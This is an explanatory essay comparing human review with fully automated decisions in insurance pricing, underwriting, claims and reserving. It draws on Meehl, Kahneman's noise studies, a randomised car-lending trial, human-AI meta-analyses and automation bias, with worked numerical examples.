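# Human judgement in automated actuarial decisions: augmented intelligence compared with artificial intelligence that decides alone

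## What augmented intelligence means, and which actuarial decisions are automated

Augmented intelligence is the use of a computer system to inform or improve a decision that a person makes. For example, a program may analyse an applicant's medical report and suggest a premium to the employee who will set it. An automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. An applicant might enter answers on a website, where a model scores them and a price or refusal appears a few seconds later. Many insurers use both approaches, sometimes with the same model.

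The same software can support human judgement or decide alone, depending on how an insurer uses it. In *What Is Augmented Intelligence?*, Kawamoto quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who says augmented intelligence results from how an organisation chooses to implement the technology. Suppose a model gives a claim a fraud score of 0.83. A member of staff might treat the score as advice and weigh it against the rest of the file, or the payment system might block every claim above 0.80, which makes the decision automatic.

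Whether a decision is automated does not depend on how sophisticated the system is. *All bugs are insects, not all insects are bugs* (2025), by a working party of the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, separates automation, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, from artificial intelligence, which performs tasks that call for reasoning or interpretation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a US aviation design standard, uses the word more broadly, for any device that independently does what a person used to do. The broader sense suits insurance better, because an old rule that declines every applicant over 75 decides alone, as a neural network does. The working party reasonably rates fixed rules as lower risk, since staff can trace what they do, but a traceable rule can still wrongly decline thousands of applicants in the same way.

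### Who makes the decisions

An insurer collects a premium from each customer and promises to pay if a specified loss occurs. Actuaries use probability and statistics to work out what those promises will cost. They qualify through examinations and answer to a professional association. *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (The Actuary, 2026) points out that the association can sanction the actuary who signs a piece of work but cannot sanction an algorithm. Underwriters decide whether the insurer should take on a particular person, building or ship, and on what terms. After a loss, claims handlers (called adjusters in the US) establish what happened, whether the policy covers it and how much the insurer owes.

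Any of these people is a reviewer when they check a model's output, before or after it takes effect. A referral sends a case from the automated process to a reviewer. In an override, the reviewer replaces the model's output with another decision or figure. Most of the controversy is about adverse decisions, which go against the customer, such as a refusal of cover, a higher premium or a denied claim.

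### From man-computer symbiosis to hybrid intelligence

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed dividing mental work between people and computers. People would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. He drew this from a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding papers, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had the results of six experiments in comparable form, he needed only seconds to see the answer.

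Licklider also described an arrangement that he did not count as partnership. Some "semi-automatic" systems had begun as fully automatic projects and fallen short, so people stayed on to do whatever the engineers had failed to automate. An underwriting department can easily end up like this, with software handling the applications it can and people handling the rest. Licklider did not expect even the true partnership to last. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, and allowed that the interim could be 10 years or 500. The founding argument for augmentation therefore applied only to that interim, and we need evidence to tell whether it has ended for a given insurance decision.

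In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out a framework for extending what people can do with complex problems. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), treats the person as one part of a system that also includes tools, language, working methods and training. Changing one part affects how useful the others are. For example, an insurer that buys a better fraud model but keeps its claims handlers' screens, targets and training the same has changed only one part of the system.

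The best-known actuary to take up this view is James Guszcza, formerly Deloitte's chief data scientist in the United States, who prefers the term "hybrid intelligence". *Actually intelligent AI* (Guszcza, 2025), a set of slides for American insurance regulators, describes it as designing processes in which people and machines work together, which requires psychology and ethics as well as statistics. His favourite example is a chess tournament, recounted in Actuarial Review's *How Actuarial Science Can Benefit from AI…and Vice Versa*, in which two amateurs with three off-the-shelf programs beat both grandmasters and the best computers of the day because they had a better way of working with their machines. The example gives little support to a claim about insurance, because it is a single tournament, the programs were far weaker than today's, and chess players find out within hours whether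 they were right, while an estimate of future claims can take years to prove wrong.

Guszcza's insurance example is more persuasive. Actuarial Review's *Professionalizing Artificial Intelligence* reports a talk in which he described the "last mile problem", where a model correctly separates good risks from bad, but underwriters give discounts to the good risks without surcharging the bad. In an invented example, half the customers cost £80 a year, half cost £120, and all pay £100 at first. If underwriters cut the premium to £80 for the cheaper half and leave the other half at £100, the average premium falls to £90 while the average cost stays at £100, so the insurer loses money even though the model is accurate. Guszcza also quoted the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross as saying that human judges do worse than almost any regression equation, so he was not defending unaided intuition.

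*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of people and machines that reaches goals neither could reach alone. Augmented intelligence in the ordinary sense requires much less. If a person makes a decision with a model's advice, that counts as augmented intelligence even if the person does worse than the model would have done alone.

Actuaries face the same choice when they use AI in their own work. Ingram, in *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, cites a survey by the Society of Actuaries, a North American professional body, in which about 80% of respondents used AI in the summer of 2025, most of them for under five hours a week. Ingram contrasts colleagues who treat AI as a copilot with those who treat it as a bounded tool. An actuary in the second group splits a programming job into pieces, has AI code each piece separately and assembles them,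 keeping control of the design. Handing over the whole project and checking it afterwards is quicker, but Ingram thinks it tempts people to rely on AI too much.

### Four decisions and how far each is automated

**Pricing.** A pricing model estimates what a customer's claims will cost over the coming year, usually by multiplying how often similar customers claim by the average size of a claim. A driver with an 8% chance of a £3,000 claim has an expected cost of £240, to which the insurer adds expenses and profit. Actuaries choose the model and the customer characteristics it uses, managers approve the result, and in much of the United States the insurer must also file its rates with a regulator. Software then calculates each car or home quote without an employee reviewing it. For a factory or a fleet of lorries, an underwriter typically starts from the model's figure and negotiates. AI may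 also take over some of the preparation. At the meeting covered by Actuarial Review, Frank Chang, a former president of the Casualty Actuarial Society, said AI could build the exhibits for a rate filing and pick out the exceptional factors for an actuary to examine.

In underwriting, an automated system produces a score, a risk class or a recommendation to accept, decline or refer the application. Simple applications for motor, home or modest life cover are often decided without human involvement if the answers satisfy preset rules, which insurers call straight-through processing. Applications that fail the rules are referred to an underwriter or refused automatically, depending on the insurer. Underwriters still decide whether to accept large commercial risks, using model output as advice.

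**Claims.** Models extract facts from invoices and reports, estimate repair costs, score claims for fraud and sort them by urgency. Small, uncomplicated claims can go straight to payment, while handlers deal with disputed, large or suspicious ones. The home insurer Hippo designed a new AI workflow to let its current staff handle 30–35% more claims, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026). That figure is a design target, not a measured result. *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) suggests that managers want people to keep making the decisions. However, an automated task can nearly decide a claim. For example, many home policies cover a burst pipe but exclude a slow leak, so the outcome may depend on whether software summarises a plumber's report as "gradual damage".

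**Reserving.** A reserve is the money an insurer sets aside for claims that have happened but that it has not yet paid. A model estimates it by projecting past payment patterns forward. If the insurer has paid £40 million on last year's accidents, and earlier years suggest that the final bill will be 1.5 times the amount paid by this stage, the model gives a final cost of £60 million and a reserve of £20 million. Software does nearly all of this arithmetic, but people still choose the figure. An actuary reviews the 1.5 multiplier, changes it if the past seems a poor guide, and recommends a reserve to the directors, who are responsible for the accounts. Insurers are also starting to use generative AI, which produces text and other content, for related tasks. The Society of Actuaries (2026) lists drafting an initial report and creating synthetic data to test models among its uses.

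Survey evidence for 2026 fits this picture only loosely, because it counts companies and tools and doesn't measure the share of decisions that no person sees. The EU insurance supervisor's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (EIOPA, 2024) found AI in use at 50% of the non-life insurers and 24% of the life insurers that responded to its survey. A later survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries, published in February (EIOPA, 2026), found nearly two-thirds using generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal uses, such as data extraction and underwriting assistants, made up 64% of those reported, and DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) includes decision support among them. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), a law-firm summary, adds that insurers still treat human approval as a core principle and have little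 appetite for AI agents that act by themselves. The later survey covers only generative AI, so it leaves out the rating engines and acceptance rules that have issued quotes and refusals unaided for years and that make most fully automated insurance decisions.

Each of the four areas also includes decisions at two levels. Some concern a single customer, such as a quote, a refusal or a payment. Others concern a whole model or portfolio, such as which characteristics may affect the price, what score triggers a refusal, or what factor to apply to a year of claims. An underwriter who reads one file may notice that a typing error has turned a mild illness into a grave one, but can't tell from that file that the model refuses one district twice as often as its neighbour. An actuary can see that pattern in the totals, but not the typing error. The amount of human involvement can differ between the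 two levels. In car insurance pricing, people deliberate for months over the model, but no one then considers the individual price.

### Levels of automation, and the human in or on the loop

Engineers describe the range between advice and full automation in finer detail. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree on a ten-level scale. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the scale. The insurance examples below are illustrations.

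| Level | What the computer does | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An underwriter prices a ship from a paper file |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every available set of terms |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three suitable premiums |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one recommended premium |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | A refusal goes out when the underwriter clicks "approve" |
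| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | A refusal goes out at midnight unless the underwriter stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The system pays a claim and lists it for the handler |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The handler can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The handler hears only of payments that the system flags |
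| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The website issues a price that no employee sees |

A claims system might read invoices at level 10, recommend a payment at level 4 and send the money at level 5, so a single level for the whole system would hide these differences.

Insurers and regulators more often use two broader terms. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has approved it, which corresponds to level 5 and below. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can step in, as at levels 6 and 7. Levels 8 and 9 fit this description badly, because nobody can watch what the system does not report. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when staff are too busy to review every file. If nobody reads a file that the system proposes to refuse, it waits at level 5 but is refused at level 6.

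Monitoring is also hard work because, as Cummings notes, people struggle to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. This is a problem for a claims handler who watches a stream of mostly correct payments all day. Cummings also reports a criticism that the scale concentrates on dividing authority between person and computer and neglects how the two might collaborate. This gap is serious for insurance because Level 5 covers both an underwriter who studies each file and one who clicks "approve" without reading.

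### Three tests of what a system is

Because the label and the level can both mislead, it helps to ask three things about the person in the arrangement.

If a case waits until the person acts, the decision depends on their approval. If the decision takes effect even when the person does nothing, they are at most on the loop.

What a reviewer can add depends partly on whether they have information the model lacks, such as a surveyor's letter, a telephone call with the broker, or the knowledge that a town finished its flood barrier last spring. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and score can still catch an absurd entry, such as a birth date in 1857, but is otherwise repeating the model's calculation by eye.

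*Can the person change the outcome without penalty?* The penalty is usually informal, such as extra paperwork, a missed productivity target, or blame for wrongly overriding the model when people who wrongly accept its output are not blamed.

An underwriter might spend 40 seconds approving each of a model's refusals. The insurer describes her as a human in the loop, which is right in the sense that no refusal goes out if she does nothing.

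At 40 seconds a case, the reviewer gets through 90 an hour and has no time to open a medical report or call a broker. If her screen shows only the application form and a score, she knows almost nothing that the model did not have. Adding one line from the applicant's doctor that the model cannot read would change this, and she would have time to read it.

Now suppose that an approval takes one click, while an override needs a written justification and a manager's signature, which take fifteen minutes in all, or as long as about 22 approvals. Her name is on the file if an applicant she accepts later makes a large claim, but nobody at the insurer finds out if she wrongly refuses someone, because that applicant goes elsewhere. She is allowed to disagree with the system, but these conditions discourage her from doing so, even without automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's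 output.

On those facts she is in the loop, but the refusals are still automated decisions, because clicking is not the same as considering the individual case. The difference can matter a good deal where the law attaches duties to automated decisions. The 40 seconds alone do not prove that the refusals are automated, since that would be more than enough time if every refusal in her queue concerned a house in a country where the insurer does no business.

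### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate what a model contributes to a decision, prediction, from what a person should contribute, judgement. Prediction estimates how likely something is, such as a loss or a fraud, and judgement determines how much each kind of error matters. According to The Actuary's summary of their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, they argue that as prediction becomes cheaper, its relative value falls and the value of its complements, above all human judgement, rises.

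A suspicious claim shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the model's probability that the claim is fraudulent, *F* the cost of paying a fraudulent claim and *H* the cost of denying an honest one. Denial has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose the claim is for £2,000, so *F* is £2,000. An insurer that counts only the complaint and the lost customer might also put *H* at £2,000, and should then deny any claim with a fraud probability above 50%. An insurer that also counts the hardship to an honest family might put *H* at £8,000, and should then deny only above 80%. If the fraud probability is 60%, the first insurer should deny the claim and the second should pay it, even though both accept the same prediction. More data would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not determine what *H* should be.

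Actuaries tend to use "judgement" more loosely than economists do. The Actuary applies the word to setting defensible assumptions and prudent margins, and to writing documentation for regulators. Some of that is judgement in the economists' sense. Setting a prudent margin, for example, means deciding that holding too little money is worse than holding too much, and a better forecast would not replace that decision. But when a reserving actuary changes the 1.5 because the claims department has started paying faster, she is correcting a prediction, and a model with the right data might do it better.

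The economists also distinguish whether AI can do a task better than a person from how the whole system of decisions should change once it can. In fraud control, much of the answer to the second question depends on the threshold, the score at which the system denies a claim. An automated system still needs a value for *H*, and whoever chooses the threshold supplies one, whether or not they realise it. Likewise, for the underwriter with 40 seconds a file, whoever set the refusal threshold exercised the judgement months earlier, for every applicant.

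## Measuring whether a person improves on the model

To find out whether a reviewer improves on a model, an insurer needs to test the reviewer alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same cases. Evaluations often leave out the model alone. Suppose claims handlers can tell a fair repair bill from an inflated one 60% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with a model's advice, while the model alone is right 80% of the time. Without the last figure, the insurer would see that the advice helps the handlers, but not that it would make fewer errors by using the model alone.

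The insurer tests handlers on, say, 400 old claims whose true cost it now knows and which it did not use to build the model. One handler judges each claim without the model, and a different handler judges it with the model's advice. The insurer assigns handlers at random so that the better ones don't all end up with the model. With 400 claims and an accuracy of about 70%, luck can move each result by 4 or 5 percentage points either way, so establishing a small improvement takes thousands of claims.

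### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical judgement, meaning whatever an expert does informally in their head, with statistical rules, which predict from past frequencies as an actuary's table does. He concluded that the rule would never do worse than the expert under three conditions, which Recht (2025) restates in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The question must have a short list of possible answers, the expert and the rule must have the same information, and both must be scored on their average success over many cases.

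His earliest evidence was a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the men this method marked as safe to release, 86% kept to their parole, compared with 85% and 80% of the men two prison psychiatrists picked. Of the men it marked as likely to break parole, 51% did so, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the method classified every prisoner.

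Later reviews found much the same. Recht reports one from 2000 covering 136 predictions. The rule was more accurate than the experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the experts were clearly ahead in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

Recht argues that the scoring almost guarantees this. Take 100 drivers whose recorded details are identical, 8 of whom will make a claim this year. A common way to score a forecast is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, which counts as 1 for a claim and 0 for none. If *q* is the share who claim and *p* is the forecast for everyone in the group, the average score is

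*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*²,

and a lower score is better. The score is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is simply the group's claim rate. Forecasting 8% for everyone scores 0.0736. An underwriter who follows hunches, and gives half the drivers 4% and the other half 12%, scores 0.0752 if the hunches are worthless. If they are good, and 6 of the 8 claims come from the 12% half, the score improves to 0.0720.

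These drivers have identical records, so the underwriter can only beat the group's rate by knowing something that the records leave out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance for this Friday near zero, while the actuarial table still gives 90%. Similarly, a motor insurance model might forecast an 8% chance of a claim on a car that its owner scrapped last week.

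Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but replied that someone should count how often they are right when they say a case is different, so that "always the actuary will have the final word". This is the right test for overrides. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 50 of its outputs. If 30 overrides correct a mistake and 20 spoil a right answer, errors fall from 100 to 90. The reviewer's detection rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that they correct, is 30%. Their false override rate, the share of its right outputs that they wrongly change, is 2.2%. Because a good model is right far more often than it is wrong, even a low false override rate can outweigh the corrections. At 4%, with the same detection rate, the reviewer would spoil 36 right answers and errors would rise to 106.

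Recht does not think statistical rules should always make the final decision. They lose accuracy as the population changes, and some medical risk scores stop working well within a few years but stay in use for decades. An average score also leaves out anything nobody chose to measure, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average.

### How much underwriters and claims handlers disagree

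Experts do badly partly because they disagree with each other about identical cases. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) define noise as chance variation between judgements that should match, and distinguish it from bias, which is consistent error in one direction. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads four pounds too low, and noisy if its reading changes each time you step on it. Kahneman and colleagues consider freedom from noise the main advantage of a formula, since it always returns the same output for the same input.

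The best-known figures come from an insurer. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reviews a later book, also called *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Two of the three asked the insurer's underwriters to price identical policies and its claims adjusters to value identical claims. The median difference was 55% between underwriters and 43% between adjusters. At 55%, one underwriter might quote £7,250 and another £12,750 for the same policy. The insurer's executives had expected about 10%, as Kahneman recalled in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*.

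Anyone can run such an audit in a day. Kahneman and colleagues studied two financial firms, where managers wrote several realistic case files. In each firm, 50 to 70 employees put a dollar value on two to four of the cases without knowing that the exercise tested consistency. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two values by their average, so $600 and $1,000 give 400 ÷ 800, or 50%. The average across pairs was 48% in one firm and 60% in the other. Employees with at least five years in the job were about as inconsistent, with averages of 46% and 62%.

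These errors do not cancel out across an insurer's book of business, because customers turn down quotes that are too high and accept ones that are too low. The insurer therefore loses good business and keeps underpriced policies. According to strategy+business, one senior executive put the annual cost of noise in the insurer's underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A noise audit is quick because it does not require knowing the right answers. For the same reason, it cannot show which underwriter was right or whether a model would do better. A model that always quotes £5,000 for that policy has no noise but may still be badly wrong. The figures also may not apply to ordinary car or home insurance. In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says the cases concerned cover for financial firms against fraud, which were everyday work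 for those specialists but expensive and presumably harder to standardise.

Insurers sometimes explain such disagreements by profession, describing underwriters as optimistic and actuaries as gloomy. Lo, Patel and Calder, in *Judgmental Topics In P&C Companies*, tested this at a global property and casualty insurer in 2013. They sent colleagues four series of past figures and asked for the most likely value in the next year, with a prize for the best response. The series were airline accidents, small Atlantic hurricanes, Australian inflation and a set of random numbers, all labelled too vaguely for expertise to help. The 62 underwriters and 58 analysts (actuaries, risk managers and finance staff) gave very similar ranges of answers, but answers varied widely within each group. The survey gives no support to the stereotype, though it doesn't prove that the professions think alike, because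 the people who chose to reply may have been the more analytical ones.

Much of the variation came from how people read the data. The random numbers came from a distribution with a mean of 8%, but the last one was 18.3%. Among respondents who explained their answers, the 54% who assumed no trend forecast 8.5% on average, while the 21% who saw an upward trend forecast 12.1%. Lo and colleagues did not test a model, but their published data allow the comparison. The simple average of the 20 numbers is 7.9%, which is closer to the true mean than either group's average forecast. A straight line fitted to the same numbers gives 11.0%, which is nearly as far off as the average forecast of those who saw a trend. Whoever decides whether to fit a line can make the same mistake as the forecasters, so "the model alone" still depends on human judgement.

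### A randomised trial in car lending

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a top-ten American car-loan company that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. The company randomly assigned each application to a human or the model, which rules out one side simply having received safer borrowers. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships went through this process, and 140,000 became loans.

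The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates for the algorithm than for human underwriters, both in relative terms. Profit on the human-underwritten loans was 26.4% of the money invested. The algorithm's profit was 2.7 percentage points higher, and its default rate was 1.6 points lower. Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit, but the loans that had reached the end of their original term showed a similar gain of 2.5 points.

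Jansen and colleagues describe the machine in an online appendix as an equation from a regression on the borrower's risk factors. The underwriters used written guidelines to place each borrower in a tier, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from pricing each borrower separately, which the underwriters could also have done with better guidelines.

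Incentives explain another part of the gap between the machine and the underwriters. The lender restricted, and charged more for, loans to high-risk borrowers above 125% of the car's value. It also had to outbid other lenders for each loan in an auction, so underwriters had reason to favour risky borrowers just under that limit and offer them a low rate. The gap was much wider for those loans. After three years, the machine's default rate was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', and its profits were 27.9% higher. The underwriters may have known that these borrowers were risky. If so, better predictions would not have changed their decisions much, but a change in how the lender rewarded them might have.

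The gap also widened on complex loans, while people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk ones. This raises doubts about the common plan of automating the easy cases and giving people the hard ones. But Jansen and colleagues defined complexity as how hard it was to predict default from the recorded data, as it may be for a borrower with little credit history. A loan can be complex in this sense even when a person could discover nothing about it that the equation would miss.

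In car lending, as in personal insurance, an underwriter prices the risk that a customer will cost the company money, business often arrives through an intermediary, and staff may gain from winning customers whose losses appear later. The result should apply best to motor or home insurance, where companies have records of many similar customers. It applies less well to insurance for a chemical plant or a satellite. Roughly a fifth of the loans defaulted, and the lender could lose no more than it had lent, whereas a commercial insurer may see one enormous claim in 20 years and have little data to learn from. A commercial underwriter can also reduce the risk, for example by requiring sprinklers.

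Profit is also a narrow measure. The machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so borrowers paid for some of the gain. The trial supplies only two of the three results, because no group of underwriters saw the machine's answer before deciding. Jansen and colleagues mention a 2020 study of lending in which human discretion improved on a machine's recommendations.

### Beating the person, and beating both

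The largest body of evidence with results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers call it "human augmentation" when the combination beats the person alone and "synergy" when it beats both the person and the AI. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy.

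Two tasks from one study show how this happens. The AI was equally accurate on both, and the researchers used the same screen design and recruited from the same pool of people.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people gained 14 points from the AI's help but still did worse than the AI alone. In the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement, while those who are bad at it override the AI when it is right. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

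Vaccaro and colleagues averaged experiments that measured different things by converting each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a small correction for small samples. Overall, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If claims handlers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would mean a loss of 2.3 points. Compared with the person alone, the combination did better, with a *g* of +0.64. An insurer could therefore report a sizeable improvement or a small loss from the same trial, depending on the comparison it chose.

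The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54. An insurer should therefore find out whether the person or the AI does better alone on a given decision before asking how to design a review. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence, although designers have put a lot of work into both. The effect did vary with the kind of task. It was −0.27 for choosing from a fixed list, as in accepting or refusing an application, and +0.19 for creating something open-ended, such as text or an image, although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

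Several things limit what an insurer can conclude from this. The results varied enormously between experiments, and many of the participants were students or online workers who did not do the task for a living. The +0.64 may be too high, since there were signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. The −0.23 may be slightly too negative, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to pick one that was raised by chance. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, and only three assigned the person and the AI different parts of the work in advance.

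Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. A reviewer who makes the average slightly worse but catches the occasional £5 million mistake may be well worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting errors by what they cost. Where the law requires a person to decide, the model cannot decide alone, so the useful comparison is between a person with the model and a person without it.

### Whether people learn when to trust the model

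*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practising first or being told the correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on outcomes. Under those conditions, it is hard to see how anyone could learn when to distrust a system.

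Studies that gave people feedback had better results (*g* = +0.12) than those that didn't (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when people also saw the AI's explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may simply make advice more persuasive until people have seen the advice turn out wrong a few times.

The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate of +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. As Berger and colleagues say, only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle the question.

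Underwriters get little feedback on their decisions, because prices set too low can take years to show up as losses and wrongful refusals usually never come to light. Claims handlers get feedback sooner, since an engineer's inspection can confirm or contradict a repair estimate within weeks. Berger and colleagues warn that slow or noisy feedback hinders learning, so a review that works in a claims department may fail in underwriting even if the staff are equally able.

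### The arithmetic of combining two estimates

Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers collect independent judgements from people and AI and combine them statistically. Researchers can calculate how much a person could improve a numerical estimate, such as the final cost of a claim.

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation *M* of 10, in thousands of pounds, and the person's errors have a standard deviation *P* of 20. Neither is too high or too low on average. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the insurer gives the person's figure a weight of *w* and the model's figure a weight of 1 − *w*, the square of the combined error is

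*w*² × *P*² + (1 − *w*)² × *M*² + 2 × *w* × (1 − *w*) × *r* × *M* × *P*.

The weight that makes this smallest is

*w* = (*M*² − *r* × *M* × *P*) / (*M*² + *P*² − 2 × *r* × *M* × *P*).

With independent errors, *r* is 0 and the best weight on the person is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. The squared error is then 0.04 × 400 + 0.64 × 100 = 80, so the combined error is 8.9, compared with 10 for the model alone. The person improves the estimate despite being only half as accurate as the model. A plain average gives the person too much weight, and its error of 11.2 is worse than the model's.

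| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the person | Error with the best weight | Error with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 13.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the person adds nothing. When the model's estimate is £10,000 too high, the person's is also £10,000 too high on average, so the gap between the two does not help to correct the model's error. In general, the person stops being useful once the correlation reaches *M* ÷ *P*. Even people and models that work separately will share some errors, because they rely on the same documents. If the applicant has understated the age of the building, both estimates will probably be too low.

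Seeing the model's answer first further raises the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the model's. Suppose a reviewer whose own errors are unrelated to the model's sees its figure and moves halfway towards it. If the model's figure is £30,000 too high, its error raises the reviewer's figure by £15,000. Across many claims, the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.45. The reviewer's new figure is a plain average of the two, so if the insurer uses it as the final answer, the error is 11.2, compared with 10 for the model alone.

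If an insurer knew that the reviewer always moved exactly halfway towards the model's figure, it could calculate the reviewer's original estimate, reweight it and recover the 8.9. But real reviewers move by different amounts on different files, and usually nobody records what they thought beforehand. Worse, a reviewer who finds the model's figure plausible may stop reading before the surveyor's letter on page 12. The letter then never influences anyone's estimate, and reweighting can't recover the information in it. A fair test of the person alone therefore requires recording their estimate before they see the model's.

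A fixed weight also works badly in broken-leg cases, where the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. If she has just learned that a claimant has withdrawn the claim, her estimate should get nearly all the weight on that file, even if 0.2 is right for the rest. The formula describes ordinary disagreements, in which neither estimate is based on decisive information.

### What a stronger model changes

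The experiments in the meta-analysis end in June 2023, and Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same ones, so neither study tests people working with today's much stronger models. The split by whether the person or the model was better alone suggests that, as models improve, adding a person will help with fewer decisions and hurt more of them.

If a new model cuts the error from 10 to 5 while the person's stays at 20, the best weight on the person falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, even if their errors are independent. The combined error is then 4.9, barely better than the model's 5. A correlation of only 0.25 between their errors would reduce the best weight on the person to zero. An insurer that keeps the old weight of 0.2 gets an error of 5.7, so human review, which improved on the old model, now gives a worse result than the new model alone. The three results need measuring again after each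 major upgrade.

Stronger models can also use more of the file. Meehl had to assume that someone would put observations into machine-readable form, but Recht points out that large language models can now process detailed medical records. A doctor's letter that once only the underwriter could interpret may become an input to the model. The reviewer would then have to find facts outside the file, for instance by ringing the broker or visiting the site.

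## How reviewers come to follow wrong model output

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, leads reviewers to make two kinds of error. A commission error is following a system's wrong advice. For example, an underwriter might refuse an applicant because a model misread "no history of cancer" in a doctor's letter. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a claims handler pays an inflated repair bill that the fraud model failed to detect. Insurers find omission errors harder to count because there is no record of the warnings a system failed to give.

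### When following the model is reasonable

A reviewer can follow wrong model output without being biased. Suppose a model is right about 95% of claims, a handler working alone is right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, only the model will be right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and only the handler in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. They therefore disagree on 23% of claims, and the model is right in 19/23 = 83% of those disagreements. A handler with no specific reason to doubt the model does best to accept its answer, even though it will be wrong in the other 17%.

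Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term "automation bias" only when the person following a system has evidence against its output within reach. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at the evidence, and strong when the person sees it and follows the system anyway. A claims handler who accepts a model's refusal without opening the plumber's report shows the weak form. One who reads that a pipe burst overnight, and still approves a refusal for "gradual damage", shows the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues would not blame automation bias for the errors of someone whose unreasonable workload left no real chance to check. If an insurer allows its underwriters 40 seconds a file, the fault may lie with whoever set that pace.

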